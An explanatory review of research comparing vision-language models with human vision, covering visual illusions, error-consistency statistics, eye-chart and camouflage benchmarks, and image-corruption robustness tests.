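Each illusion has eight normal and reversed images, so one setting gives 8 × 3 × 16 = 384 answers at each level. Suppose that 225 answers name the side that looks longer to people, 75 name the other side and 84 are "same". Then D is 225 / (225 + 75), or 0.75. A model that always named the top line would match the illusion on either the normal or the reversed images and contradict it on the others, so its D would be 0.5. Sonnet's actual D for the Müller-Lyer lines was 1.00 at levels 0 and 6.

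For the yes/no questions, the measure is

Δ = share of illusory answers on illusion images − share on control images

In the Hering figure, a fan of lines behind two straight lines makes them look bowed. Sonnet with thinking gave the illusory answer for about 93% of the illusion images at level 0 and almost none of the controls, so Δ was 0.93 − 0.00 = 0.93. In the Ouchi pattern, a patch of bars seems to drift against bars that run in another direction. Sonnet reported movement in nearly all of these images and nearly all of the controls, in which the bars run the same way, so Δ was 1.00 − 1.00 = 0. Without the controls, Sonnet would have seemed more susceptible to the Ouchi pattern than to the Hering figure.

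### Actual size and apparent size

When Watanabe asked about the physical fact, illusory answers fell to 13% for Haiku without thinking, 3% for Haiku with thinking, and less than 1% for Sonnet in either setting. They returned when he asked about appearance, making up between 71% and 89% of answers even at level 6, immediately after he had told the models the truth. The warning reduced illusory answers, but telling a model that the picture was an illusion, or giving its name, didn't.

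The models in RCID barely distinguished between these two kinds of question. Sonnet and Haiku clearly do, but the difference may come as much from using simple drawings instead of realistic scenes as from the models being newer.

The direction of the answers suggests that the models used more than the general shape of the figure. At level 6, D averaged 0.85 for Sonnet with thinking (95% interval 0.74 to 0.96), 0.77 for Haiku with thinking and 0.55 for Haiku without thinking. The last value is close to what a fixed preference would produce. Watanabe calls an effect stimulus-driven if the interval for D lies entirely above 0.5 and enough answers name a side, or if the interval for Δ lies above 0. By this standard, 16 of the 25 illusions had stimulus-driven effects on Sonnet with thinking, 14 on Haiku with thinking, 13 on Sonnet without thinking and 6 on Haiku without thinking.

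The successes included the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures and the checker shadow, in which a shadow makes two identical grey squares look different. The vertical-horizontal illusion, in which a vertical line looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length, had no such effect at level 6 in any setting. Fame alone would not explain the difference, because the vertical-horizontal illusion is also well known.

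### Five figures that models answered from memory

The controls are the important evidence for the other kind of failure. The models gave the illusory answer to almost all controls for the Fraser spiral, the Ouchi pattern, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Kanizsa triangle. The Kanizsa figure has notched discs that seem to mark the corners of a triangle. Watanabe turned the notches outwards so that people no longer saw the triangle, but the models still reported a triangle in 90–100% of cases. Sonnet reported it more often on these controls than on the real illusion.

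The fifth figure was the rotating snakes, a pattern of discs that appear to turn. All four settings usually reported rotation in controls that look still to people. Haiku named the same direction whatever the pattern, so its D was about 0.5. Sonnet with thinking named the direction predicted by the order of light and dark segments, with a D of 0.99. It apparently recognised the figure and assumed movement, but used details in the image to choose the direction.

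Before the main experiment, Watanabe checked summaries of the models' reasoning and found that they contained the illusion's name and typical answer before the model gave its own answer. This also suggests that the models recognised the pictures.

The false fact at level −1 provides some evidence in the other direction. On illusion images, the models mostly named the illusion side even after Watanabe had told them that the other side was larger (D between 0.81 and 0.87). On controls with no real difference, Sonnet accepted such a claim about 84% of the time, so the illusion image seems to have outweighed a claim that Sonnet would otherwise have accepted. Haiku without thinking is harder to interpret, because on controls it tended to name the side opposite the stated one. The words "even so" in the question may have prompted it to contradict the claim, which on illusion images also produces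 the illusory answer.

### What reversal can't rule out

Swapping the fins controls for a preference for the top line, but not for knowledge of the illusion. A model might have learned from text that outward fins make a line look longer. It could then get a D of 1.00 by using the image only to find the fins and applying the rule, without any distortion in how it represents length. Watanabe accepts that the models may have learned how people describe such figures, and that his data can't distinguish this from a human-like illusion.

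The near-absence of illusory answers at level 2 has a similar weakness. In the normal and reversed two-sided figures, the objects are equal, so a model can answer correctly by recalling the textbook answer. Watanabe did include real 10% differences, and at level 0 three of the four settings detected them in at least 99% of cases (Haiku without thinking detected 77%). But these differences appeared only in controls, which had no fins or surrounding circles to suggest a famous illusion, and GPT-5 did far better on altered controls than on altered illusions. Watanabe's results therefore don't show that Sonnet 5.5 would pass Ullman's test.

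The study has other limits. Watanabe collected no human data and took the expected direction of each illusion from published research, so some of his drawings may affect people less than expected, or differently. Both models come from one developer, Anthropic, and the paper is a preprint by a single author. He used Claude Code, another Anthropic product, to help with the code, the analysis and drafts of the paper. The images, answers and code are public, so others can check them.

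The missing experiment would put real differences into the illusion figures and increase them gradually. People see the two Müller-Lyer lines as equal only when the line with inward fins is longer by a certain amount, which measures the size of the illusion. If a model had only learned which line is supposed to look longer, there would be no particular reason for its answer to switch at the same point. Watanabe's program already takes fin length and fin angle as settings, so a researcher could also check whether the switching point changes with them, as it does in people.

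## If people and machines give the same answers, is the cause the same?

If Claude Sonnet 5.5 switched its answer at the same difference in length as people do, that would be better evidence of a shared cause than one matching answer, but it wouldn't be proof. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list in different ways but always return the same result, so nobody could tell from the output which one had produced it.

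Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence of a shared cause. Two observers who each read 90 of 100 plates may have missed the same ten plates or two entirely different sets of ten. Geirhos and colleagues therefore compare which images each observer gets wrong. They argue that two systems using the same strategy should find the same images difficult. On this view, shared mistakes are necessary for a shared strategy but, as with the sorting programs, not sufficient.

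### Counting shared mistakes

Their measure is called error consistency. It is the same kappa statistic that compared the plates with the anomaloscope, (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), applied here to whether each answer was right or wrong. Observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what two unrelated observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would reach by chance:

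expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two observers who each get 90 of 100 images right have an expected agreement of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 if their errors are independent. If they miss the same ten images, they agree on all 100 and κ is 1. If they share five of their ten misses, they agree on 90 and κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. If they share none, they agree on 80 and κ is −0.11.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ in terms of copying. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce their level of agreement. A κ of 0.44 corresponds to copying 44% of the results.

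κ ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person sees no digit on a plate and a model gives its stock answer of 74, κ counts both as the same mistake. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore also use misclassification agreement in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, which measures how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer.

### Why most plates can't compare failures

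Suppose that people read 90% of a set of plates and a model reads 30%, which is close to the scores in Ling's study. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. Out of 100 plates, people miss ten and the model misses 70. Agreement is highest if all ten of the plates that people miss are among the model's 70. Both are then wrong on ten plates and right on 30, so observed agreement is 0.40, and

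κ = (0.40 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.06 / 0.66 ≈ 0.09

A model could therefore fail on every plate that people fail on and still have a κ of only 0.09, which looks like almost no relationship. (Geirhos and colleagues give a general limit, which is looser, at about 0.14 here, because it uses only expected agreement rather than both accuracies.) κ is even less useful if people read every plate, because Klein and colleagues prove that it is then 0 for any model that makes mistakes.

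In a small test, κ can also reach its maximum by chance. With the same accuracies on ten plates, people would miss one and the model seven. Even if the model's failures were unrelated to people's, there would be a 70% chance that its seven included the plate people missed, giving the maximum κ.

Plates that people nearly always read and models nearly always miss can show that the models are worse, but not whether they fail in the same way as people. Harder plates may not solve this, because fading the colours would probably hurt the model too. If people could read only half of the plates and the model still read 30%, κ could go as high as 0.60, but if the model's score fell to 5%, the limit would be back at 0.10. Researchers could instead flash the plates so briefly that only people found them harder, but then people and the model would be taking different tests.

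Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of about 75%, never above 90%. Ling's human quiz had only ten plates and an average accuracy of 89%, so it couldn't serve this purpose, and it wasn't meant to.

### What researchers have measured

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure in 2020 to sixteen convolutional networks and to CORnet-S, a network with brain-inspired feedback loops that its developers had called the best current model of the pathway primates use to recognise objects. The images included the 1,280 with conflicting outlines and textures, such as the cat with elephant skin. On these, κ averaged 0.331 between people. Between people and networks, it was 0.068 for ResNet-50, 0.066 for CORnet-S and 0.080 for AlexNet, which dates from 2012. CORnet-S and ResNet-50, a standard network, had a κ of 0.711 with each other, which means they made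 mistakes on largely the same images.

Some of the gap between people and networks may come from how κ is calculated. In the later data that Klein and colleagues reanalysed, pairs of people were closer in accuracy than people and models were, which raises the maximum κ they can reach. Black silhouettes are a fairer test in this respect. People averaged 75% on them and the networks 54%, so κ could reach 0.56. On the silhouettes, networks that did better on ordinary photographs also made mistakes more like people's, but this wasn't true on the mixed images or line drawings.

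Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, released software for making such comparisons, with more than 50 models. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reported that Imagen, a model built to generate pictures, made the most human-like mistakes recorded at that point, though its mistakes still matched people's substantially less than people's matched each other's. These older results concern image classifiers and picture generators rather than VLMs.

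None of the early rankings included confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues calculated them by drawing trials at random from the original data, with repeats allowed, recomputing κ each time and keeping the middle 95% of the results. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines that the 2021 study had found. That difference held up in the reanalysis, but most differences between models didn't. Every model's interval overlapped with that of the next model in the ranking, and any of the top ten models on the Brain-Score leaderboard could have been the true second.

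Another weakness is that averages mix easy and hopeless images. To address this, Xu and colleagues put 65 types and degrees of distortion, such as blur and low contrast, on one scale according to how far each lowered human accuracy. In the hardest group, people did no better than chance and their mistakes had little in common, so those images can't show whether a model fails like a person. On images of moderate difficulty, several models' wrong answers were close to people's, but people still agreed with each other more than with the models about which images were hard.

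In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested much newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave 45 models, including 30 VLMs, 80 black silhouettes to sort into 16 categories and compared the answers with those of ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, who averaged about 72%. Only four of the 34 also matched the average κ between two people (0.489). All four were commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. SigLIP, a vision encoder, was more accurate than people but shared few of their mistakes. The old LLaVA-1.5 was less accurate than people but had the most human-like mistakes of the seven open VLMs.

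A current VLM can match people on this measure, but 80 images is far below the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human value, and Athreya and Malladi claim only parity. κ for individual pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The two people at 0.150 presumably had the same kind of visual system, so a low κ on a set this small is poor evidence that two observers work differently.

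A match on silhouettes is also weak evidence of a match on other tasks. Athreya and Malladi scored the same models on picking the odd colour out of three, picking the odd object out of three, and counting the colours in a scatterplot. The models' human-likeness rankings agreed only weakly across tasks, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. They did not test the models on dot plates.

### Performance and competence

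A κ value reflects behaviour under one set of test conditions, which may suit one observer better than the other. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, addresses this with a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is what a system does on a particular test, and competence, which is the ability it has. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, a machine's strange failure may reflect a deep difference from people or only something superficial about the test.

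*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* lists the distinction among its warnings. It adds that a task's extra demands can hide what a model can do, as the yes/no format did for Qwen2-VL-2B on Ling's clean controls.

People could also use the distinction to excuse any failure by claiming that the ability is there but hidden. Such a claim is worthless unless the model succeeds under some condition. For the pictures with hidden words, the model succeeded when the pictures were shrunk.

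Funke and colleagues turn this kind of caution into five checks, which apply to dot plates as follows:

1. Isolate the property in question. A person and a VLM differ in their eyes, their training and how they give answers, so a gap in scores doesn't show which of these is responsible.
2. Make the conditions as equal as possible, and state the differences that remain.
3. Distinguish a mechanism that is enough for the task from one that the task requires.
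4. Test whether a finding holds for other fonts, colours and dot layouts before generalising from it.
5. Resist the assumption that a machine must solve a task the way a person would.

Kim and colleagues (2018) found that small networks had trouble judging whether two shapes were the same, unless they had an attention mechanism. They concluded that feedback like the brain's was probably important for such tasks. Funke and colleagues then trained an ordinary ResNet-50, which has no feedback, on 28,000 images per task, and it did well. Feedback may have helped the small networks, and people may well use it, but the task doesn't require it.

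Their best example of unequal conditions uses small pieces of photographs. Shimon Ullman and colleagues (2016), who are not connected with *The Illusion-Illusion*, cropped or coarsened pictures step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who could name it fell by 0.71 on average, compared with a drop of 0.14 for machine vision programs on the same crops. The researchers concluded that people use features and processes that the programs lacked.

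But people's failures had determined where the cropping stopped. When Funke and colleagues repeated the procedure with a network choosing the crops, the network's drop was 0.99. Recognition therefore collapses in both people and networks, but on different crops. The two numbers aren't quite the same quantity, since the human figure is a share of people and the network figure is the probability that a single network gave to the right answer. Still, the original conclusion depended on testing machines with images selected for people.

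The same could be true of plates. A search for plates that a VLM can barely read might produce ones quite different from Ishihara's.

### Four chatbots and an eye chart

The conditions most likely to differ between a patient and a VLM are viewing time, resolution, instructions and, for the VLM alone, how the picture reaches it. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) provide evidence on most of these in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*. They used the tumbling-E chart, which opticians use for people who can't read Roman letters. Each symbol is an E pointing in one of four directions, and the viewer says which.

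Each of their six E charts had 61 symbols in eleven rows. On four charts all the Es pointed the same way, and on the other two the directions were mixed. Operators uploaded the charts to the consumer chat versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, in a fast mode and a thinking mode. Half the prompts included a rule for working out the direction from the E's spine. The table shows accuracy across both prompts and how many percentage points the rule added or took away.

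| Model | Fast | Thinking | Effect of rule, fast | Effect of rule, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% | +0.4 | +1.8 |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% | −8.3 | −9.4 |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% | +24.9 | +3.8 |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% | −7.6 | −12.9 |

We can learn little about the cause of errors from an accuracy score such as Claude's 76.3%. A person with slightly blurred vision might get the same score by missing the smallest rows of the chart. But Claude in fast mode correctly read every E that pointed down and misread every E that pointed up, whatever its size, mostly calling them "down".

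In the image experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, people saw each picture for a fraction of a second. A VLM's closest equivalent to more viewing time is thinking mode, though it isn't the same as a longer look. Thinking mode raised Grok's score by more than 30 points, while Grok's typical time per chart rose from eight seconds to 85, but it slightly lowered GPT's score. The same product could therefore look much worse than a person or about as good, depending on the mode.

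The rule about the spine helped Grok a great deal in fast mode but made Claude and Gemini worse, so identical instructions don't guarantee equal conditions. Researchers who compare a VLM with people would do better to try several wordings and report the range of results.

Resolution is harder to equalise because chat services may resize an uploaded picture without telling the user, though the size is known for an open model. For a fair comparison with LLaVA-1.5, researchers might show people the same 336 by 336 pixels that the model receives, which would at least reveal whether the digit is still legible at that size.

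The access route made a large difference to Claude's score, but which route did better depended on the prompt. With the rule in the prompt, Claude had scored 98.6% in an earlier test through the programming interface that developers use, compared with 71.7% in the fast chat version and 73.8% in the thinking version. Wasif and colleagues emphasise this gap. Nearly all of it came from the chart pointing up, which Claude read perfectly through the programming interface. Without the rule, Claude scored only 50.1% through the programming interface, while its fast chat score works out at about 80%.

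The researchers didn't always record which version of a model they were using, so an update might explain part of this. The published confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the answers for the 61 Es on a uniform chart as independent observations, when a model nearly always gave all 61 the same answer. No people took the test, so it measures how much a VLM's score depends on the conditions, but not how far any of these models is from human performance.

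### Illusions without language

The VLMs that Watanabe tested may have learned from text how people describe illusions. Networks that have never processed text can't have done so, but some of them also respond as if deceived. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) reproduced the rotating snakes illusion in networks trained for prediction, and Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2019) reported that illusions can deceive convolutional networks.

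Such findings show that the responses of those networks, at least, can't come from anything written about the figure. They also show that a response resembling an illusion doesn't require a human eye or brain. In the terms of the third check, the networks contain something sufficient to produce the effect, but people's illusions may or may not arise in the same way.

Funke and colleagues argue that the cause can't be the same for the rotating snakes illusion, because people see the discs turn only because of blinks and small eye movements, and the network had nothing that corresponds to either. That is a strong objection to the claim that the whole mechanism is the same. Someone could still argue that eye movements only trigger the illusion in people, and that people and the network share what follows, perhaps a learned expectation about how patterns move. Matching answers can't settle this,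 so researchers would have to alter the pattern in ways that should change the illusion if the expectation is shared, and see whether the responses of people and the network change together.

Sonnet 5.5 also differs greatly from these networks. A VLM's vision encoder might distort lengths much as people do, with the language model only reporting the result. Or the encoder might represent the lengths correctly, and the language model might give the illusory answer based on its training text. On an open VLM, a researcher could train a probe to read the length of plain lines from the encoder's output, then apply it to Müller-Lyer figures. If the probe's length estimate were greater for the line with outward fins, the distortion would already be present in the encoder's output.

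### Crowding

Experiments on crowding suggest that the causes differ. Crowding is the difficulty people have in recognising something at the edge of their vision when other things surround it, even if they can easily recognise it there on its own. Doerig, Bornet and colleagues (2019) concluded from crowding that people and machines differ fundamentally in how they process local detail and the overall arrangement.

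A mismatch like this can be more informative than a match. Many mechanisms can produce the same answer, but if two observers reliably respond differently when only a target's surroundings change, they can't be processing those surroundings identically. This inference still depends on the first two checks. People see the edge of a scene much more coarsely than its centre, whereas an ordinary network receives the whole picture at one resolution, so a difference in crowding might come from the eye rather than from later grouping of shapes. The work also predates today's VLMs, so it doesn't show how they would respond.

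Still, crowding is more closely related to dot plates than silhouettes or eye charts are, because in both cases the observer must separate a target from similar elements around it. If networks and people handle those elements differently, they could misread the same plate for different reasons, and κ would count this as a shared mistake.

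## Does visual clutter expose failures that ordinary image benchmarks miss?

A misread plate can teach a developer something if it reveals a weakness that other tests missed, even if people would misread it for a different reason. Ling and colleagues believe their plates reveal such weaknesses, because recent benchmarks overlook what they call "visually adversarial scenarios".

### What "adversarial" means here

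In security research, an adversarial image is one that an attacker has computed to fool a particular model. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixels, often guided by the model's internal calculations, until the model's answer changes, though a person may notice no difference in the image. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) treats such attacks as a separate subject from the noise, blur and bad weather that affect ordinary pictures.

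Ling's program generates its plates without using any model, so they are adversarial only in the sense that their design makes the digit hard to pick out. The right term is visual clutter, which also covers the other dot plates discussed so far. An attacker who searches long enough can usually find an image that a given model misreads, so one such image is not very surprising. If nine models misread plates that nobody fitted to any of them, the models more probably share a weakness. A model that reads every plate could still have no defence against images computed to fool it.

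Selection can blur the distinction, as when Shahgir and colleagues filtered IllusionVQA by what GPT-4V could already describe.

### What the claim requires

To show that clutter exposes something new, researchers need three findings:

1. The models do well on ordinary image benchmarks and on clean controls.
2. They fail the cluttered versions, which people can read.
3. Their scores on existing tests don't already predict how badly they will fail.

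GPT-4o scored far lower on Ling's plates than on the clean controls, which is good evidence that clutter caused the failure. But Ling and colleagues didn't check whether a developer could have predicted the low score from existing results. If so, the developer had no need for the plates.

### Nine tasks in camouflage

Zhang and colleagues built ChromouVQA to test more than reading numbers. They made its 70,200 camouflaged images from 17,100 black-and-white silhouettes. Ten people and 15 models not trained on camouflage answered nine kinds of question. The table gives the scores of people and three of the models, and the last column shows one of these models, Qwen, after the team trained it on camouflage.

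| Task | People | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a calculation | 84.6% | 13.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 59.6% |
| Recognise text, a number or an animal | 89.7% | 19.0% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 47.7% |
| Recognise it behind circles | 82.1% | 11.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| Recognise it after rotation | 81.6% | 11.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 28.0% |
| Count the shapes | 97.4% | 19.2% | 52.8% | 0.8% | 87.9% |
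| List the different shapes | 87.1% | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 28.7% |
| Find the quadrant with the odd shape | 87.5% | 36.1% | 31.3% | 27.5% | 84.9% |
| Find the quadrant with the largest shape | 100% | 53.9% | 59.3% | 26.3% | 89.8% |
| Put the quadrants in order of shape size | 85.4% | 16.3% | 12.1% | 6.0% | 92.7% |
| **Average of the nine tasks** | 88.4% | 20.4% | 18.1% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| **Clean silhouettes** | 100% | 77.4% | 86.7% | 60.4% | 71.9% |

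GPT-4o had the best average of the untrained models. The newest models in the study date from mid-2025.

Finding the odd shape and finding the largest shape each have four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. Guessing the order of four quadrants is right one time in 24, or about 4%. A model that guessed on these three tasks and got everything else wrong would average 6.0%, barely less than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 6.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that finding the odd or largest shape is easier because models are good at local comparisons. If GPT-4o guessed whenever it couldn't identify the right shape, its score of 36.1% on the odd shape means it identified the shape about 15% of the time, and its 53.9% on the largest means about 39%. By that measure, only finding the largest shape was clearly easier than ordinary recognition.

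Some models did much worse than the 25% expected from guessing on tasks with four options. Claude Haiku 3.5 found the odd shape in 1.1% of images, which suggests that it often didn't name a quadrant, perhaps because it reported seeing no shapes. The scores therefore depend partly on how often a model guesses, which affects the conclusion that larger models aren't always better. Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged 2.1% and the much smaller 3B version 6.0%, but the 3B version's lead came from the two four-option tasks, where it scored almost exactly 25% on each and the 32B version scored about 5%. On the other seven tasks, the larger model did slightly better (1.3% against 0.6%), though both scores are close to zero.

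### Colours and filling shapes

The team took nine palettes from real Ishihara plates. The figure and background had two colours each in some palettes, three or four in others, and more than four in the rest. The team made another 16 palettes by sampling two to five colours each for the figure and background, avoiding near-duplicates. Together with the different filling shapes, the palettes gave 61 combinations.

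Accuracy was fairly stable across the sampled palettes but fell on the Ishihara palettes with three or four colours. Crosses were the hardest filling shape, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their fragmented outlines. A developer would learn more from these comparisons than from the overall average, although most models scored so low that no factor could lower their accuracy much further.

The tasks also require different abilities. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the shapes correctly in over half of the images but recognised almost none of the hidden figures. If it wasn't guessing among a few likely counts, it could separate the shapes from the background well enough to count them, and its difficulty was in identifying them.

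### Failures on the clean silhouettes

Eight of the 15 models got more than half of the clean silhouettes wrong. Phi-4-Multimodal got only 12.0% of them right, so its 4.2% on the camouflaged images is hardly evidence about clutter. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 came much closer to passing this control, so their drop on the camouflaged images is more informative.

Even for them, the control is incomplete because the results include only one silhouette score per model. GPT-4o's score of 3.3% at listing the different shapes might be due to the camouflage or to having to give every name in alphabetical order. A separate silhouette score for each task would settle this. Weak controls may matter less for newer models, since most of those Athreya and Malladi tested were more accurate than people on another set of silhouettes.

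The silhouette scores also allow a rough check of how predictable the camouflage scores are. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. With d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 292) / (15 × 224) ≈ 0.48

This is a new calculation from the published scores, not a result Zhang and colleagues report. It means that models that read silhouettes better tended to do better on the camouflaged images, with many exceptions.

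With only 15 models, the correlation estimate is very uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval from just below 0 to about 0.8. It also depends heavily on the four Qwen models, which all did poorly on camouflage relative to their silhouette scores. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.75.

On the task of recognising text, numbers and animals, which is the closest to reading an ordinary plate, the correlation with silhouettes is only 0.07. This is weak evidence that plates measure something entirely separate, because 11 of the 15 models scored below 5% on this task, so small differences in answering habits could easily change their order.

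### Training on pairs of images

Zhang and colleagues then trained three of the open models on 10,800 pairs, each consisting of a silhouette and its camouflaged version. For each image, they averaged the encoder's output over all patches to get a single list of numbers. *Contrastive training* changes the encoder so that a camouflaged image's list becomes more like that of its own silhouette than those of other silhouettes. The team combined this with ordinary training on the questions and answers:

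total loss = α × contrastive loss + (1 − α) × answer loss

The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and α sets the balance between its two parts. With α at 0.5, scores rose from 6.9% to 61.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 18.6% to 60.6% for InternVL-2.5-8B and from 8.1% to 56.6% for LLaVA-1.6-7B. None of the models needed the silhouettes to answer the test questions.

The gain came mainly from the contrastive loss. Qwen reached only 31.7% when the team trained it on the answers alone (α = 0), but 59.5% with contrastive training alone (α = 1). The contrastive loss depends only on the encoder's output, so at α = 1 the projection and the language model get no training signal. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from learning what kind of answer the test expects. This result also fits the Turing Eye Test, where Gao and colleagues got large gains by training the encoder and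 almost none by training the language model.

The trained model still doesn't perform like a person. It was better than people at ordering shapes by size, but recognised only 30.0% of the figures behind circles, compared with 82.1% for people. As with the earlier training experiments, the same program made the training and test images. The team also didn't report scores on other benchmarks before and after training, so it's unclear whether the model improved at anything besides this kind of camouflage.

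### Corrupted photographs

Before anyone gave dot plates to VLMs, researchers tested image classifiers on altered or unusual photographs. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions at several strengths. ObjectNet, from the same year, contains new photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. Other researchers cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto different backgrounds. Classifiers of that period lost accuracy on all three types of test, which shows that photographs can also expose failures that a standard test set misses.

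Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from images and found that backgrounds still affect VLMs. There are also much newer results on image corruption. Saxena and colleagues altered the images of two existing benchmarks in 49 ways, most of them at three strengths, giving 133 settings. They tested 11 open models, including versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3, and based their main results on nine of them. These nine scored between 85% and 91% on the unaltered images of MMBench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions about images.

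Most mild alterations made little difference, but a few were very damaging. Each model's worst setting lowered its accuracy by between 26 and 34 percentage points. How bad an image looked did not reliably predict how much accuracy fell. Severe darkening lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, while mild "glass blur", which distorts fine detail as frosted glass does, lowered it by 8.1. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are more sensitive to changes in spatial structure, such as stretching or resampling, than to changes in brightness or noise.

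Turning the images upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded alterations did at full strength. Those 39 include the alterations closest to visual clutter: blocking out parts of the image, adding a watermark and laying text over it. Some of the damage from flipping may not be a robustness failure, though, because turning a picture upside down changes the right answer to a question about what is at the top. Similarly, inverting the colours, which lowered the score by 10.1 points, changes the right answer to a question about colour.

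Saxena and colleagues also removed the images altogether. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions with the image and 42.0% without it, so the image was worth 48.2 points. They divide the drop from an alteration by this figure:

relative corruption error = drop in accuracy / benefit of the image

The model's worst drop was 30.2 points, about 63% of the 48.2 points the image had contributed. Ling's plates have an advantage here because guessing the number almost never works, so nearly all of a model's score has to come from the image.

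A small drop in accuracy on altered images is not a sign of robustness when a model gets little from the images to begin with. On MMMU-Pro, a harder benchmark of college-level questions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with images and 24.4% without, and altering the images raised its accuracy by about half a point on average. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes a related problem, in which VLMs' answers can appear more robust than their visual processing because so little visual information reaches the answers.

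A model's accuracy can also stay the same while its individual answers change. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, applied 19 kinds of corruption to questions for 13 VLMs. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because some wrong answers became right, while the models' probabilities for the answer options became less reliable. They therefore track questions that a model originally got right separately from those it got wrong. Researchers could do the same with plates and clean controls, because a model that reads a plate correctly after failing its control may have made a lucky guess.

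The best evidence that robustness scores add information concerns these photographic corruptions. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites MMRobustBench, which applied 14 corruptions to seven existing benchmarks and showed only a weak correlation between robustness and accuracy. A model's ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its robustness to corruption. But this supports corruption tests in general, and since developers already have those, plates need to reveal something that corrupted photographs don't.

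### Camouflaged animals

Natural camouflage resembles a dot plate more than blur does, because the observer has to separate a figure from a background of similar colours and textures. But researchers can't set its difficulty as they can with a plate. *SeamCam* (2026) proposes a measure of how hard a camouflaged animal is to detect, and compares the measure's results with people's majority judgements of pairs of images. An earlier measure, CamOT, agreed with people only slightly more often than random guessing would. Without a reliable scale, nobody can tell whether a model fails on the same kinds of camouflage as people or only on images that are hard for everyone.

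*CFCamo* (2026), a useful comparison with ChromouVQA's training, trained Qwen3-VL-4B to detect camouflaged objects, or to abstain when there were none, and then retested it on four general benchmarks, including MMBench. The model got better at detecting camouflage, but its scores on all four benchmarks stayed within 1% of their starting values. The researchers retested it to check that the training had done no harm.

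It also shows that general benchmarks can miss a change in how well a model handles camouflage. Two versions of the same model scored almost the same on all four general benchmarks but differed in their ability to find a hidden animal. Part of the improvement could come from learning when to abstain rather than from seeing better. Even so, this is more direct evidence for testing camouflage separately than the correlation with silhouettes, because it compares versions of one model. It supports tests with natural camouflage, but would support dot plates only if models that improved at one also improved at the other.

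### BabyVision

Some newer tests use tasks drawn from research on child development instead of eye clinics. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions of 22 types, such as finding the shadow that matches an object, following a line through a tangle and counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. Gemini also scored about 20 points below six-year-olds on a subset of 20 questions, though all the children came from one school.

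Chen and colleagues say that BabyVision exposes a kind of failure that existing benchmarks miss, and they contrast Gemini's BabyVision score with its 92.8% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions. The gap doesn't establish that clutter was responsible, because BabyVision has no uncluttered controls. A model might lose a line because other lines cross it, or because it has trouble following even a single line. Gemini's average also combines very different scores, such as 83.3% on one type of line task and 13.2% on another, each with perhaps 20 questions or fewer.

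By August 2026, the scores were much higher. The table shows results that Alibaba's Qwen team published in its model card for Qwen3.8-27B. RealWorldQA is an ordinary benchmark of real-world perception.

| Model | RealWorldQA | BabyVision | BabyVision with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.9% | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 86.9% | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 84.1% | 28.9% | not reported |
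| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 12.6% | not reported |

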